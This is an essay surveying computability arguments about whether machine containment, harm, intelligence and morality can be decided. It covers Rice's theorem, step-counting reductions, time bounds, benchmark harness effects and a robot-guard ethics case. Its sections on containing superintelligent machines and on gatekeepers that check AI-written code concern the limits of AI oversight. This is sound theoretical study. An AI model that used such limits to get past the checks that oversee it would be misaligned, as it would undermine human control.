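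It does require a harmless encoding, because T is arbitrary and may write a secret on its own tape, for instance by writing out every possible string in turn. If a leak means that a classified string literally appears on the tape, the encoding is easy. Fox's machines may use tape symbols outside the alphabet of the classified strings, so K can do all its work in two such symbols. K's head movements could also reveal what T is doing. To prevent this, K can sweep back and forth for each step of T over a stretch of tape that grows at a fixed rate, so that its movements depend only on how many steps have passed.

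A cleverer observer might translate the two symbols back into ordinary letters. If Fox's condition counts every conceivable translation as a leak, every tape leaks every secret, because a translation can turn any text into the launch codes. No machine would be contained, so a program that always prints "no" would be a correct verifier. Fox considers forbidding all computable translations from unclassified to classified strings but drops the idea as impractical. It is in fact impossible, because a program that ignores its input and prints a secret is such a translation.

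Between these extremes are definitions that allow the observer only some translations. K then needs an encoding that no permitted translation can undo. Perhaps no such encoding exists for some definition, and the reduction fails. But under that definition, any machine that can run arbitrary programs would leak on some input, however it ran them. Every superintelligent machine, as Alfonseca and colleagues define the term, can run arbitrary programs, so a verifier could presumably reject all such machines without examining them.

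One could also object that the secret is part of K's rule table, where anyone with K's description can find it even if T never halts. A small change removes the secret from the table. Let K keep its own input on the tape, run T on I beside it, and output its own input if T halts. If T halts, K turns a classified input into a classified output, which breaks Fox's condition on outputs. If T runs forever, K outputs nothing. A classified input would stay visible on the tape, but this is true of every machine that receives one and leaves it there. Fox calls a machine "manifestly contained" if it returns unclassified inputs and gives no output for any others.

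Rice's theorem can still apply indirectly. Suppose a program can turn any machine into a quiet version that computes the same function and leaks nothing, except perhaps through its output. A verifier for containment, applied to the quiet version, would determine whether the original machine ever outputs a secret. That trait is semantic, and Rice's theorem rules out deciding it.

### What Fox refutes

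Fox shows that a trait can be non-trivial without Rice's theorem making it undecidable. To apply the theorem to intelligence, Alfonseca and colleagues needed to show that intelligence depends only on the function a machine computes, and they did not. Fox does not refute proofs of undecidability by direct reduction, and such a proof works for containment as he defines it if a harmless encoding exists.

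Harm may well be syntactic too. A program that calls HarmHumans() and then loops forever has no output, so it computes the same function as a program that only loops. If harm is an act during the run, only the first program is harmful, so Rice's theorem does not cover harm. Theorem 1 of Alfonseca and colleagues still holds, because its reduction does not require harm to depend on the function computed.

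Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, extends that reduction to a large group of such traits. In his setting, a gatekeeper reads programs written by an AI assistant and decides which may run. An observer can see a program perform a forbidden operation, publish a value or return an answer, but cannot see its internal steps and has no clock. Pérez-Acle proves that no program can decide a rule that depends only on these visible events, if the rule permits some programs and forbids others. The proof follows Rice's, but replaces the empty function with a program that never does anything visible. It assumes that a program can simulate another without the simulated operations having any visible effect. Fox's observer watches the tape, so the result covers his version of containment only with a harmless encoding.

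Pérez-Acle also treats confidentiality, but defines it differently from Fox. A program receives a secret bit, 0 or 1, and keeps it confidential if it publishes the same sequence of values in both cases. For example, a program might publish 0 at once if the bit is 0, but if the bit is 1, first run T on I and publish 0 only if T halts. This program leaks the bit exactly when T runs forever. No program can confirm every case in which T runs forever, so no program can confirm every leak. Leaks are easier to confirm under Fox's definition, at least if a program can recognise them, because the kind of search that finds an output of "DELETE" will also find a leak.

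Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, holds that the properties relevant to safety are semantic, because "safety is about what the system does, not about its source code". He defines an alignment property as a set of functions, so Rice's theorem applies to it. But this definition cannot separate Fox's machine N from the contained machine M, because they compute the same function, even though N displays a secret to anyone who can see its tape. A run has effects that are distinct from both source code and input-output behaviour. These effects may matter little for a chatbot on a sealed server, because users see only its replies, but they matter more if an attacker can read the server's memory.

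Fox's paper has circulated as a preprint since 2024 and seems to have drawn no published reply. Pérez-Acle compares his results with Rice's and with those of Alfonseca and colleagues, but does not discuss Fox. Fox was also not the first to ask how Rice's theorem might extend to the way a program computes, which logicians call its intensional side. *Computability in the Lattice of Equivalence Relations* (2017) cites two earlier papers that Fox does not, Andrea Asperti's *The Intensional Content of Rice's Theorem* (2008) and Jean-Yves Moyen and Jakob Grue Simonsen's *More intensional versions of Rice's Theorem* (2016).

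## Does a limit on running time make a trait decidable?

Speed is probably the most practical of the traits that Rice's theorem doesn't cover. A program that takes a century to find the right dose of a drug computes the same function as one that takes a second, but only the faster program can help a patient. Fox suspects that many traits people want in machines include a limit on running time, and he shows that Rice's theorem covers none of these traits. They may still be undecidable for other reasons, depending on how much time the limit allows and which inputs the trait concerns.

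### Why Rice's theorem does not cover timed traits

Fox defines resources in general, using axioms that the computer scientist Manuel Blum published in 1967. A resource measure assigns a whole number to a machine and an input, under two conditions:

1. The number exists exactly when the machine halts on that input.
2. A program can decide, for any machine, input and number n, whether the measure equals n.

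Running time meets both conditions, since a program can check whether a machine takes exactly n steps by running it for n steps. Memory meets them too. A machine that stays within n squares has finitely many possible combinations of tape contents, head position and state, so it must either halt or repeat a combination and so run forever. A measure that was 0 for every run that halts would meet condition 1 but fail condition 2, because checking whether it equals 0 would solve the halting problem.

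A trait is time-bounded if there is a computable function t such that every machine with the trait halts within t(n) steps on every input of length n. For example, "adds any two numbers correctly within (n + 100)³ steps" is time-bounded, but "runs in polynomial time" is not, because each machine may have its own polynomial. For any number m, some polynomial-time machine takes m steps on the empty input, so no single function limits them all.

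Fox proves in Proposition 9 that every non-trivial time-bounded trait is syntactic. If a machine M has the trait, it halts within t(0) steps on the empty input. Adding t(0) + 1 idle steps to the start of M gives a machine that computes the same function but breaks the limit, so it lacks the trait. Fox proves the same for any resource he calls discriminating, which means that every machine has an equivalent that uses more of the resource on every input. Memory is also discriminating, because a programmer can always make a machine fill extra squares with junk.

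Fox also claims that a trait is time-bounded if and only if it is memory-bounded. Every time-bounded trait is memory-bounded, because a machine that halts quickly has no time to visit many squares. But the converse fails for traits whose machines can have any number of states. For every m, there is a machine that moves back and forth between two squares for m steps, using its states to count, and then halts. All these machines use two squares, but no single time limit covers them. Proposition 9 does not depend on this claim.

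Since Rice's theorem does not apply, Fox recommends theorems about syntactic traits, such as his own Theorem 8. That theorem requires the trait to contain at least one whole machine class, and a time-bounded trait never does, because every machine has an equivalent that is too slow. Applying the theorem to the opposite trait also fails, because the theorem allows only finitely many exceptions and M has infinitely many slow copies. So Theorem 8 cannot show that any time-bounded trait is undecidable.

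### The step-counting construction

The reduction behind Rice's theorem also fails under a time limit. Its machine Q first runs the program P to the end, so Q may exceed the limit even if P halts. A verifier could then correctly reject Q whether or not P halts.

The solution is to run the other program only for as many steps as the input is long. Let G be a machine that has the trait, let T be any Turing machine and let I be an input for T. Write a machine K that does the following with an input of length n:

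1. Run T on I for n steps, counting the steps needed to write out I.
2. If T has not halted, do what G would do.
3. If T has halted, misbehave and stop.

K always halts, because G does. If T runs forever on I, K gives the same output as G on every input. If T halts on I after k steps, K misbehaves on every input of length k or more. K therefore has the trait exactly when T never halts on I, so a general verifier for the trait would decide the halting problem.

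For the adding trait, G can be any reasonably fast adding machine, and misbehaving can mean printing a sum 1 too large. If T halts after a million steps, K adds correctly on every input shorter than a million symbols and gets every longer one wrong. Testing K on ordinary sums would not expose the error. Reading the code would reveal line 3, but not whether K ever reaches it. If T is the search for an odd perfect number, K is a correct adder if and only if no such number exists.

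K keeps to the time limit whether or not T halts, so the verifier's task would be no easier if every machine it judged were guaranteed to be fast. A program can test a machine on one sum after another, allowing (n + 100)³ steps for each, and it will find a wrong or late answer in finite time if there is one. Lacking the trait is therefore semi-decidable, but having it is not.

The construction works only under certain conditions:

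- Inputs can be of any length. If nobody ever types more than 1,000 symbols, K's behaviour depends only on whether T halts within 1,000 steps, which anyone can find out by running T.
- The time limit has room for the extra steps. K is slower than G because it also runs T, so it could break a tight limit even if T never halts. K can save time by running T for fewer than n steps, provided that the number of steps still grows without limit as inputs get longer.
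- Misbehaving on long inputs costs a machine the trait. This is not so if the trait concerns only sums of numbers below 100.
- K shares whatever else the trait requires of G. K has more states than G, for example, so the construction does not work for "adds correctly in time and has exactly 100 states". With a fixed set of tape symbols, that trait is in fact decidable, because only finitely many machines have it.

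### How much time is enough?

The simplest time-bounded trait is halting within t(n) steps on every input of length n. In *Verifying Time Complexity of Deterministic Turing Machines*, Gajser (2013) found exactly how large t(n) must be for the construction to work on this trait. He credits the idea behind most of his undecidability proofs to an answer by Emanuele Viola on a question-and-answer site.

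Very tight limits are easy to check. Suppose the limit is 5 steps for every input. A machine that always halts within 5 steps on inputs of length 5 never reads the sixth symbol of a longer input, so later symbols cannot change its behavior. A program can therefore decide whether a machine meets the limit by testing only inputs of up to 5 symbols. The same reasoning works whenever the limit is below n + 1 for at least one length n. A limit of n³ is also decidable, because it allows no steps on the empty input, so no machine meets it and the answer is always "no".

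Many proofs use machines with several tapes, one for the input and others for working. Gajser proves that the trait is undecidable for these machines whenever the limit is at least n + 1 for every n, which is roughly the time a machine needs to read its input once. One head can count steps by moving along the input while the others simulate T, so the counting takes no extra time.

The threshold is higher for Fox's machines, which have a single tape. The trait is undecidable if the limit is at least n + 1 for every n and grows at least as fast as some fixed multiple of n log n. It is decidable if the limit grows more slowly than n log n and a program can do certain calculations with the limit. The trait is therefore decidable for any limit of the form Cn + D, where C and D are whole numbers.

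The difference arises because a one-tape machine has to count steps on the same tape it uses for the simulation. Gajser's machine fills the input area with marks and sweeps its head back and forth across it. Each rightward sweep leaves only a fixed fraction of the remaining marks, so they run out after about log n sweeps. Every two sweeps, the machine simulates one or two steps of T. Each sweep takes n steps, so the whole process takes about n log n steps. It simulates only about log n steps of T, but this number grows without limit as n increases.

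Below the threshold, a verifier can use crossing sequences. A crossing sequence lists the machine's state each time its head crosses a given boundary between two neighbouring squares. This list contains all the information that the machine carries across the boundary. Gajser builds on work by Juris Hartmanis and Kojiro Kobayashi to show that, under a limit below n log n, the lists have a maximum length that a program can compute. There are then only finitely many different lists, so a long enough input must produce the same list at two boundaries. Cutting out the stretch between them does not change what the machine does on the rest of the input. Every long input is therefore made up of short pieces from a finite set, and the verifier can add up the steps for each piece to check the limit for all inputs at once.

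Gajser shows that all machines below this threshold run in linear time, within Cn + D steps for some constants C and D. They can recognise only patterns that a device with a fixed amount of memory could recognise, so they cannot check whether the brackets in a long formula match. *Accepting-Path Counting at the One-Tape n log n Threshold* (2026) uses Gajser's extension of the linear-time result to nondeterministic machines, which may have several permitted moves at each step. Ordinary computers can count steps with little overhead, so the n + 1 threshold seems more relevant to software.

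A program can decide whether a machine always halts within 5 steps, but not whether it always halts within some fixed but unspecified number of steps. To prove this, Gajser constructs a machine that runs T for at most n steps, where n is the length of the input. It halts at once if T does, and otherwise runs a little longer before halting. This machine runs in constant time exactly when T halts. Gajser also proves that no program can decide whether a machine runs in polynomial or exponential time.

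### Versions of Rice's theorem that allow for speed

In *The intensional content of Rice's theorem*, Asperti (2008) proved a general theorem about unspecified limits, which is that every non-trivial "complexity clique" is undecidable. A complexity clique is a trait that two programs either both have or both lack if they compute the same function and their running times grow at the same rate. Running times of 3n and 50n grow at the same rate because they differ only by a constant factor.

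His proof requires a universal program that can simulate any other program without changing how fast the running time grows. Baldan, Ranzato and Zhang (2022), in *Intensional Kleene and Rice theorems for abstract program semantics*, report that machines with several tapes seem to have no such program. They write that one-tape machines do have one, but that this result is folklore with no proper citation.

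"Halts within some fixed number of steps" is a complexity clique, and so is "adds correctly in polynomial time". "Halts within 5 steps" is not, because adding ten idle steps to a machine makes it exceed the limit without changing the growth rate of its running time. No time-bounded trait that some machine has is a complexity clique, since enough idle steps will make a machine exceed any limit on the empty input, so Asperti's theorem doesn't cover these traits.

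Moyen and Simonsen (2019), in *More Intensional Versions of Rice's Theorem*, weakened the assumption that a trait never splits a machine class. In the terms used here, they proved that a trait is undecidable if it contains all of one machine class and none of another, however it splits the other classes.

The short proof of Rice's theorem from Kleene's recursion theorem also proves this, because it needs only one machine whose whole class has the trait and one whose whole class lacks it.

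Suppose a checker always stops and approves every correct adding machine, however slow. It then approves a whole class of machines, so by the theorem it cannot reject every machine in any other class. It must therefore approve at least one machine that outputs "DELETE" whatever its input. Baldan and colleagues prove a more general result in which the checker wrongly approves infinitely many programs.

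A checker can avoid this consequence by rejecting some correct adders, and a time limit does that. A time-bounded trait contains no whole class, so Moyen and Simonsen's theorem does not apply to it. They also prove versions that group programs by something other than the function they compute, and one of these yields Asperti's theorem. A time-bounded trait contains no whole group under Asperti's grouping either. The step-counting construction is a simpler way to prove such a trait undecidable, as long as its conditions hold.

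### A timed test that a program can decide

Passing an exam of 1,000 questions, with an answer key and a limit of a trillion steps per question, is a decidable trait. A verifier can run any machine on each question, stop it at the limit, and compare its answers with the key. This takes at most 10¹⁵ simulated steps, so the verifier always stops, and it is right about every machine. The trait is also syntactic, because a machine that gives the same answers as a successful one fails if it is too slow. It is not time-bounded in Fox's sense, because a machine can pass and still run forever on a question outside the exam.

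The finite list and the time limit are both necessary. Without the time limit, passing depends only on the function a machine computes, and Rice's theorem makes it undecidable. Without the finite list, the step-counting construction applies. The possibilities for adding machines are:

| Which sums must be right? | With a time limit | Without a time limit |
|---|---|---|
| A fixed finite list | Decidable | Undecidable, but a program can confirm every pass |
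| All sums | Undecidable if the limit has enough room, but a program can confirm every failure | Undecidable, and no program can confirm every pass or every failure |

*The Relativity of AGI* (2026) tries to apply Rice's theorem to traits with time limits by defining an agent's behaviour as the record of its interaction with a task, provided the interaction ends within certain resource bounds. It claims that every non-trivial trait that depends only on this behaviour is undecidable. The exam is a counterexample if a program can compute the bounds. Passing it depends only on behaviour within the bounds, and some agents pass while others fail, yet a program can decide which ones pass. The proof of Rice's theorem fails here, as it does under any time limit, because running P may take Q past the bounds.

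Passing the exam is weak evidence of what a machine will do elsewhere. A machine that only looks up the 1,000 stored answers passes. K also passes an exam on adding if the longest question has n symbols and T does not halt within n steps.

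## Can it be decided whether an arbitrary machine is intelligent?

Alfonseca and colleagues also argue from computability theory that "we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived". They infer this from their loose version of Rice's theorem, giving "display superintelligence" as an example of an undecidable property. The actual theorem supports the inference only if superintelligence depends solely on the function a machine computes.

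Their own definition would supply the premise, because it requires a superintelligent program to be able to simulate a universal Turing machine. Whether a program can simulate every Turing machine depends only on the function it computes, so Rice's theorem makes that trait undecidable. But a laptop with an internet connection also fits the definition, apart from its limited memory, so the definition doesn't distinguish superintelligent machines from ordinary computers.

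Even a correct proof that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary machine is superintelligent would not show that people will be unable to tell when such a machine has arrived, because they may still recognise a particular one when they meet it.

### Does intelligence require speed?

Fox rejects the missing premise because he thinks intelligence depends partly on speed. He imagines that OpenAI had released ChatGPT in November 2022 unchanged except that it took a year to answer each question. The answers might be impressive, but he expects people would think less of its intelligence. His Conjecture 1 is that the set of intelligent machines is time-bounded. Conjecture 3 is the same claim about superintelligent machines, and Fox is more confident of it because a superintelligent machine by definition outperforms people at every intellectual activity, including bullet chess, in which each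 player has only a minute or two per game.

Every non-trivial time-bounded trait is syntactic, so if the conjectures are true, Rice's theorem covers neither trait. Fox concludes that nobody has yet proved whether intelligence is decidable.

The conjectures go well beyond Fox's examples. All the machines in a time-bounded trait must halt on every input within a single computable time limit, but an intelligent machine that searched for an odd perfect number on request might never halt. Fox also cites an argument by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that any superintelligent machine must be universal. A universal machine runs forever on some inputs, since otherwise it would decide the halting problem. So if Bostrom is right and superintelligent machines are possible, both conjectures are false.

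Fox's argument does not need the questions about perfect numbers. If ChatGPT is intelligent and a copy that idles for a year before each reply is not, then intelligence is syntactic, however either program responds to those questions.

Fox's traits are sets of programs, and a program's running time is measured in steps, not seconds. A program that takes a year per reply on one computer would take about a second on a computer 30 million times as fast. If intelligence depends on how many seconds a reply takes, the program alone does not determine whether a machine is intelligent, and the definition must also specify the hardware.

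Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, rejected such requirements. They called limits on computing resources "either superfluous, or wrong" as part of a definition of intelligence. They argued that if such limits are unavoidable, every machine is subject to them anyway. If they are avoidable, and someone discovers a vastly more powerful way to compute, it would be odd to say that the resulting machines were not intelligent. They also argued that no one would consider a rat with human abilities more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller.

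The rat is a good argument against rewarding a machine for using few resources as an end in itself. It does not help with bullet chess, where speed is part of doing the task well because a slow player loses on time. Physical limits still allow differences in speed as large as that between a second and a year.

### Is behaviour enough?

Philosophers were arguing about whether behaviour is enough for intelligence long before Fox, mostly without reference to speed. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), Block considered a doctrine he called psychologism, which holds that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. Under this doctrine, two systems could behave alike in every actual and possible situation and still differ in intelligence.

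Block's example is a machine built for the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a hidden partner and tries to tell whether it is a person or a computer. The machine contains an enormous table with a sensible reply to everything the judge might type. It only looks up replies, so it passes the test without seeming to think.

Nobody could build the machine, because its table would be too large. Legg and Hutter report that people can predict English well enough to compress it to about one bit per character. At that rate, there are roughly 2^1000, or 10^301, texts of 1,000 characters that a judge might plausibly type, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms. But the table is finite, so the machine is still a valid Turing machine, and a general verifier would have to judge it correctly.

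To apply the example to Rice's theorem, we can compare a finite table of replies with a program that works out its replies by reasoning but stops once the judge has typed 1,000 characters. The cut-off allows a finite table to reproduce all the program's replies, so the two machines compute the same function. If only the reasoning program is intelligent, then intelligence is a syntactic property and the theorem does not cover it.

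Legg and Hutter reply that they do not care how a machine gets its results. A machine that succeeds in a very wide range of situations is useful and powerful, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. If they are right, intelligence is a semantic property, and Rice's theorem makes it undecidable, provided that some machines are intelligent and some are not.

Accepting Block's view does not make a verifier possible, however. The reduction behind Rice's theorem uses a machine Q that runs a program P and then does what a machine B does. Let B be an intelligent machine with whatever internal processing Block would require. If P halts, Q replies as B does, using the same processing, but after a delay. Otherwise, Q never replies. Intelligence is therefore undecidable, unless a long enough delay can make a machine unintelligent. Fox's point about speed, unlike Block's point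 about processing, thus blocks this reduction.

Searle (1980), in *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, argued that a person could carry out any program by hand without gaining the understanding the program was supposed to produce. In his Chinese room thought experiment, a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and follows English instructions for handling Chinese symbols. His answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he has no idea what they mean. Searle concluded that designing a program is not enough to create real understanding, because a machine would also need causal powers equal to the brain's.

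Fox mentions Searle's Chinese room as a reason to doubt that input and output are all that matters. But unlike Block's argument, which separates some programs from others, Searle's applies to every program. If intelligence requires understanding and no program is enough for understanding, then no Turing machine is intelligent by virtue of its program. The trait would then be trivial, and a verifier that always prints "no" would be correct. Searle did think that some physical machines, including brains, can think. Whether a device thinks would then depend on what it is made of, which a description of its program leaves out.

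The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* lists the systems reply first among the objections. According to this reply, the man does not understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that includes the instructions and his notes, and the whole system does understand it. Searle answered that the man could memorise the instructions, work entirely in his head, and still not understand a word. If the systems reply is right, a program can be enough for intelligence, so intelligence is no longer trivial for Searle's reason, and we must ask again whether it is semantic.

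### A score for every agent

A formal definition makes it possible to check whether intelligence is semantic. Legg and Hutter proposed one that measures how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments. At each step, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, and the agent responds with an action.

In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess one head, which is right half the time. If the coins are biased, an intelligent player will notice after a while and change the guess.

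The universal intelligence of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over every environment μ that a program can compute and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the Kolmogorov complexity of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

Each extra bit in an environment's description halves its weight, so a 10-bit description gives a weight of 1/1,024 and a 30-bit description gives about a billionth. Legg and Hutter defend these weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. For example, most people continue 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions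 in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

The chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess. A simple program that keeps statistics on which actions brought rewards does better because it can exploit some pattern in many environments.

No program can compute Υ, because no program can compute Kolmogorov complexity. If one could, a short program could go through all strings in order, compute the complexity of each, and print the first whose complexity exceeds a million bits. This program would be much shorter than a million bits, yet it would print a string that no program that short can print, which is a contradiction. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, describe the measure as "only asymptotically computable", so a program can approach the true score but cannot in general tell how close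 it is.

Legg and Hutter suggest replacing K with a computable measure of complexity that also takes running time into account. This would make the weights computable, but it would not produce a general verifier. Suppose a machine counts as intelligent if its score exceeds some pass mark. The score depends only on which actions the agent chooses, and the environment waits for each one, so Fox's year-long chatbot scores the same as the ordinary one. The trait is therefore semantic, and if some machines pass and others fail, Rice's theorem makes it undecidable with either set of weights. Under this definition, Alfonseca and colleagues are right about intelligence, and Conjecture 1 is false.

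### Failing only on very long inputs

Suppose instead that Fox is right and an intelligent machine must answer within a time limit. Rice's theorem no longer applies, but the step-counting construction may. Let G be an intelligent machine and T any Turing machine. On an input of length n, let F print gibberish if T halts within n steps and behave like G otherwise. If T halts after 10^100 steps, F will be as good as G in every conversation anyone ever has, but it is unclear whether F is intelligent.

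A comparison with people suggests that intelligence can be judged on inputs of limited length. Someone who lives to 120 has fewer than four billion seconds, and at ten characters a second could read no more than 40 billion characters. People are still considered intelligent even though they could not answer a question longer than that. If the same limit applies to machines, a machine's intelligence depends only on what it does with inputs up to some fixed length.

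The trait is then decidable, because there are finitely many inputs up to that length and a machine can give only finitely many replies within the time limit. So there is a program that contains a list of every record of replies that counts as intelligent. It can run any machine on all these inputs and check whether the machine's record is on the list. Block's requirement makes no difference if it concerns only the processing in these runs, because a machine can go through only finitely many sequences of steps within the limit, counting sequences as the same if they differ only in the names of states and symbols.

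The cut-off has to be a definite number, not just "astronomically long". The time limit is also needed, because even a finite exam is undecidable without it. "Decidable" means very little in practice here, since nobody knows which program has the right list, and at one bit per character, the number of plausible inputs of 40 billion characters has about 12 billion digits.

Someone could also insist that F is not intelligent. A pupil who gets good marks by memorising all the sums of two-digit numbers has not learned to add. Perhaps intelligence is also a general ability, and a machine that is certain to break down at some length never had it. Then F is intelligent exactly when T never halts, and if the other conditions of the step-counting construction hold, intelligence is undecidable despite the time limit. Alfonseca and colleagues would then be right that intelligence is undecidable, but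 not because of Rice's theorem.

Legg and Hutter's score falls between these positions. Suppose a program can compute the weights, later rewards count for less at a fixed rate, and every agent always answers. Breaking down very late then lowers an agent's score only slightly. A program can calculate each score to any desired precision, so it can correctly pass or fail every agent except those whose scores are within a chosen margin of the pass mark. F is a problem only if G's score is almost exactly the pass mark.

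### What a finite test measures

Any test people can carry out covers a tiny sample of the possible cases. Legg and Hutter therefore kept the definition of intelligence separate from tests for it, and compared intelligence with randomness. Statisticians check a sequence for many kinds of pattern, but if passing a fixed set of checks defined randomness, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, a machine made of separate programs for number sequences, shape puzzles and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score but be almost useless at anything else.

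In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills instead of how many it has. A stock of ready-made solutions helps a system less on such a measure. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the ARC-AGI tests that grew out of his proposal, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. That definition covers far more skills than a fixed set of tests can.

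The foundation's ARC-AGI-3 test consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so a player has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and then plan. People can solve all of the games. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra received two scores on the test's semi-private games in September 2026, 62.7% and 99.9%.

The scores differ mainly because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the games. The standard harness, used for every company's models, lets the model carry forward only the notes it saves. The other harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had already reported a similar effect for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. News reports often compare Astra's 99.9%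 with Sol's 7.8%, but TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the fair comparison is with Astra's 62.7%.

In computability theory, the description of a machine has to include everything that determines its replies, so the same model in two different harnesses counts as two machines. A general verifier could correctly give them different verdicts. The question "Is GPT-6 Astra intelligent?" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies the rest of the system.

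The higher score is impressive even by Chollet's standard. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and set the human baseline for each level at the median number of actions taken by those who finished it. Astra used fewer actions than this baseline on 96% of levels with the second harness at its highest reasoning setting. It is unlikely to have relied on stored answers, since the games in the semi-private set are not openly published.

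ARC Prize nevertheless says it is "not claiming that it is AGI", and it said when it launched the test that a near-perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are deterministic and have fixed goals, unlike most of what people do. A system that could learn small games like these very quickly, but could not run a shop or bring up a child, might also score 99.9%.

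## Can it be decided whether an arbitrary machine is moral?

Sometimes the right action depends on how another program will behave, and a machine designed to act morally then faces the halting problem. Englert, Siebert and Ziegler (2014) constructed such a case in *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons*. They started from the trolley problem, a philosophical puzzle in which a switch can send a runaway trolley towards one group of people or another.

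### The engineer and the robot guard

In their story, a villain who claims to have reformed has written software that automatically controls a railway's switches. She delivers it in person with the complete source code. The software might send a train onto a track where people are working, perhaps on a certain date or after a particular sequence of signals. A robot guard detains her while it checks the code. If the software never does this on any input, the robot must eventually release her and let her install it. Otherwise, she must stay in custody.

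The robot guard's case rules out the usual excuses for a wrong choice. In the ordinary trolley problem, every choice hurts someone. In two of Englert and colleagues' other variants, an onlooker can shoot the villain to stop her diverting a trolley towards some workers. Holding fire is right in both, because in one she is about to change her mind and in the other the switch has rusted solid, but the onlooker has no way to know this. The robot guard has one clearly right choice, determined by the source code, but no program can make the right choice for every piece of software the engineer might have written.

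Englert and colleagues show that the check remains impossible even if the engineer also promises that her software is fast enough to rule out infinite loops. She promises that it takes at most cn + c steps on an input of length n, for some constant c. The proof uses the step-counting construction, in which the software simulates a program B for n steps and jumps to a marked line if B has halted. If that line sends a train towards the workers, a robot that always judged such software correctly would decide the halting problem.

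The proof needs a computer that can count steps with little overhead, such as a Turing machine with several tapes. For one-tape machines, a limit of cn + c is below Gajser's n log n threshold, and a robot could check those machines with the crossing-sequence method.

The robot can confirm guilt by trying one input after another until the software misdirects a train. It can't confirm innocence in every case, so it would either detain some honest engineers forever or make mistakes. Englert and colleagues deliberately make no claim about whether a human guard would do better.

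The robot faces this predicament partly because a rule requires it to accept all good software. A real railway could dismiss the engineer and buy its software elsewhere. It could also install a separate device that blocks any switch setting leading to an occupied track. This device would work like the watching control described earlier.

### What follows for weapons

Englert and colleagues adapt the case to weapons. In their scenario, terrorists have tampered with the autopilots of driverless vehicles, causing whole convoys to crash. The army sends drones to land on suspicious vehicles and read their software, with orders to use deadly force if and only if the software is malicious. By the same proof, no drone can always choose correctly.

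They conclude that lethal autonomous weapons cannot always act morally, even when a morally acceptable choice exists, and they support a ban. They also worry that a government could misuse the theorem to excuse a war crime as a "*provably* unavoidable exception".

The theorem refutes any promise of a weapon that always makes the right choice. It is a weaker argument for a ban, because it does not show that drones would choose worse than soldiers, who would also struggle to judge an autopilot's code. Englert and colleagues admit that the hard cases may be rare and contrived. Their concern about responsibility seems more relevant to a ban. If an autonomous weapon kills the wrong person, it may be unclear whether the producer or the owner is liable.

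They also recommend that producers of intelligent machines supply a specification, the software, and a computer-checkable proof that the software meets the specification. An engineer who delivered such a proof with her code could go free once the robot had checked it.

### If no machine can be moral

The engineer's case shows what a robot cannot work out, but whether a verifier can tell moral robots from immoral ones is a separate question. If a moral machine must judge every such engineer correctly, no machine is moral. The trait is then trivial, and a verifier that always prints "no" is correct.

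Some philosophical views lead to the same result. Englert and colleagues mention Kant's view that ethics depends on autonomy. If responsibility requires a freedom that deterministic systems lack, no deterministic Turing machine can be responsible. Fox considers the view that morality is a product of human minds, so a machine could only repeat judgements it had learned from people. He also suggests that if everyone had a say in what counts as a moral machine, their demands would conflict so badly that no machine could meet them all.

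Fox nevertheless thinks that some machines could be moral. He relies on the philosopher Derek Leben, who evaluates moral theories partly by how well they promote cooperation, which an algorithm might be able to calculate. Fox also thinks that some machines are not moral, such as one programmed never to cooperate with people. If he is right on both counts, the trait is non-trivial, and the verifier can't be correct by giving every machine the same answer.

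### The school bus

Fox defines a moral machine as one whose outputs lead to morally responsible actions and which computes those outputs in a morally responsible way. A machine that gave perfect advice but needed a data centre the size of the Earth would fail the second condition.

Fox argues that the same would be true of a machine that was too slow. He imagines a self-driving bus with twenty schoolchildren on board and less than a second to choose between three paths. It can continue straight off a 400-metre bluff, hit a cyclist at 30 km/h, or hit a car full of elderly people head-on at the equivalent of 65 km/h. If it deliberates for too long, it goes off the bluff, which Fox considers the worst outcome.

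He grants that no one would call a human driver immoral just for reacting too slowly in this situation. His argument concerns a machine that deliberates so long in almost every serious case that it hardly ever acts. He therefore proposes Conjecture 2, that the set of moral machines is time-bounded. If the conjecture is true, morality is a syntactic trait, and Rice's theorem does not apply to it.

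Like his conjecture about intelligence, this conjecture goes further than the example, because the time limit must hold for every input. A machine that always brakes in time but would run forever if given an insoluble riddle does not seem immoral.

As with intelligence, Fox can reach his conclusion about Rice's theorem without the conjecture. A copy of a moral bus-driving program that idled for a year before each output would respond too late to keep any endangered bus from going off the bluff. If the copy is not moral, then morality is a syntactic property, because the two programs give the same outputs.

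Fox suggests that his Theorem 8 might still show that morality is undecidable, once someone defines morality more precisely. If Conjecture 2 is true, the theorem cannot show this, because it never applies to time-bounded traits.

### Rules and consequences

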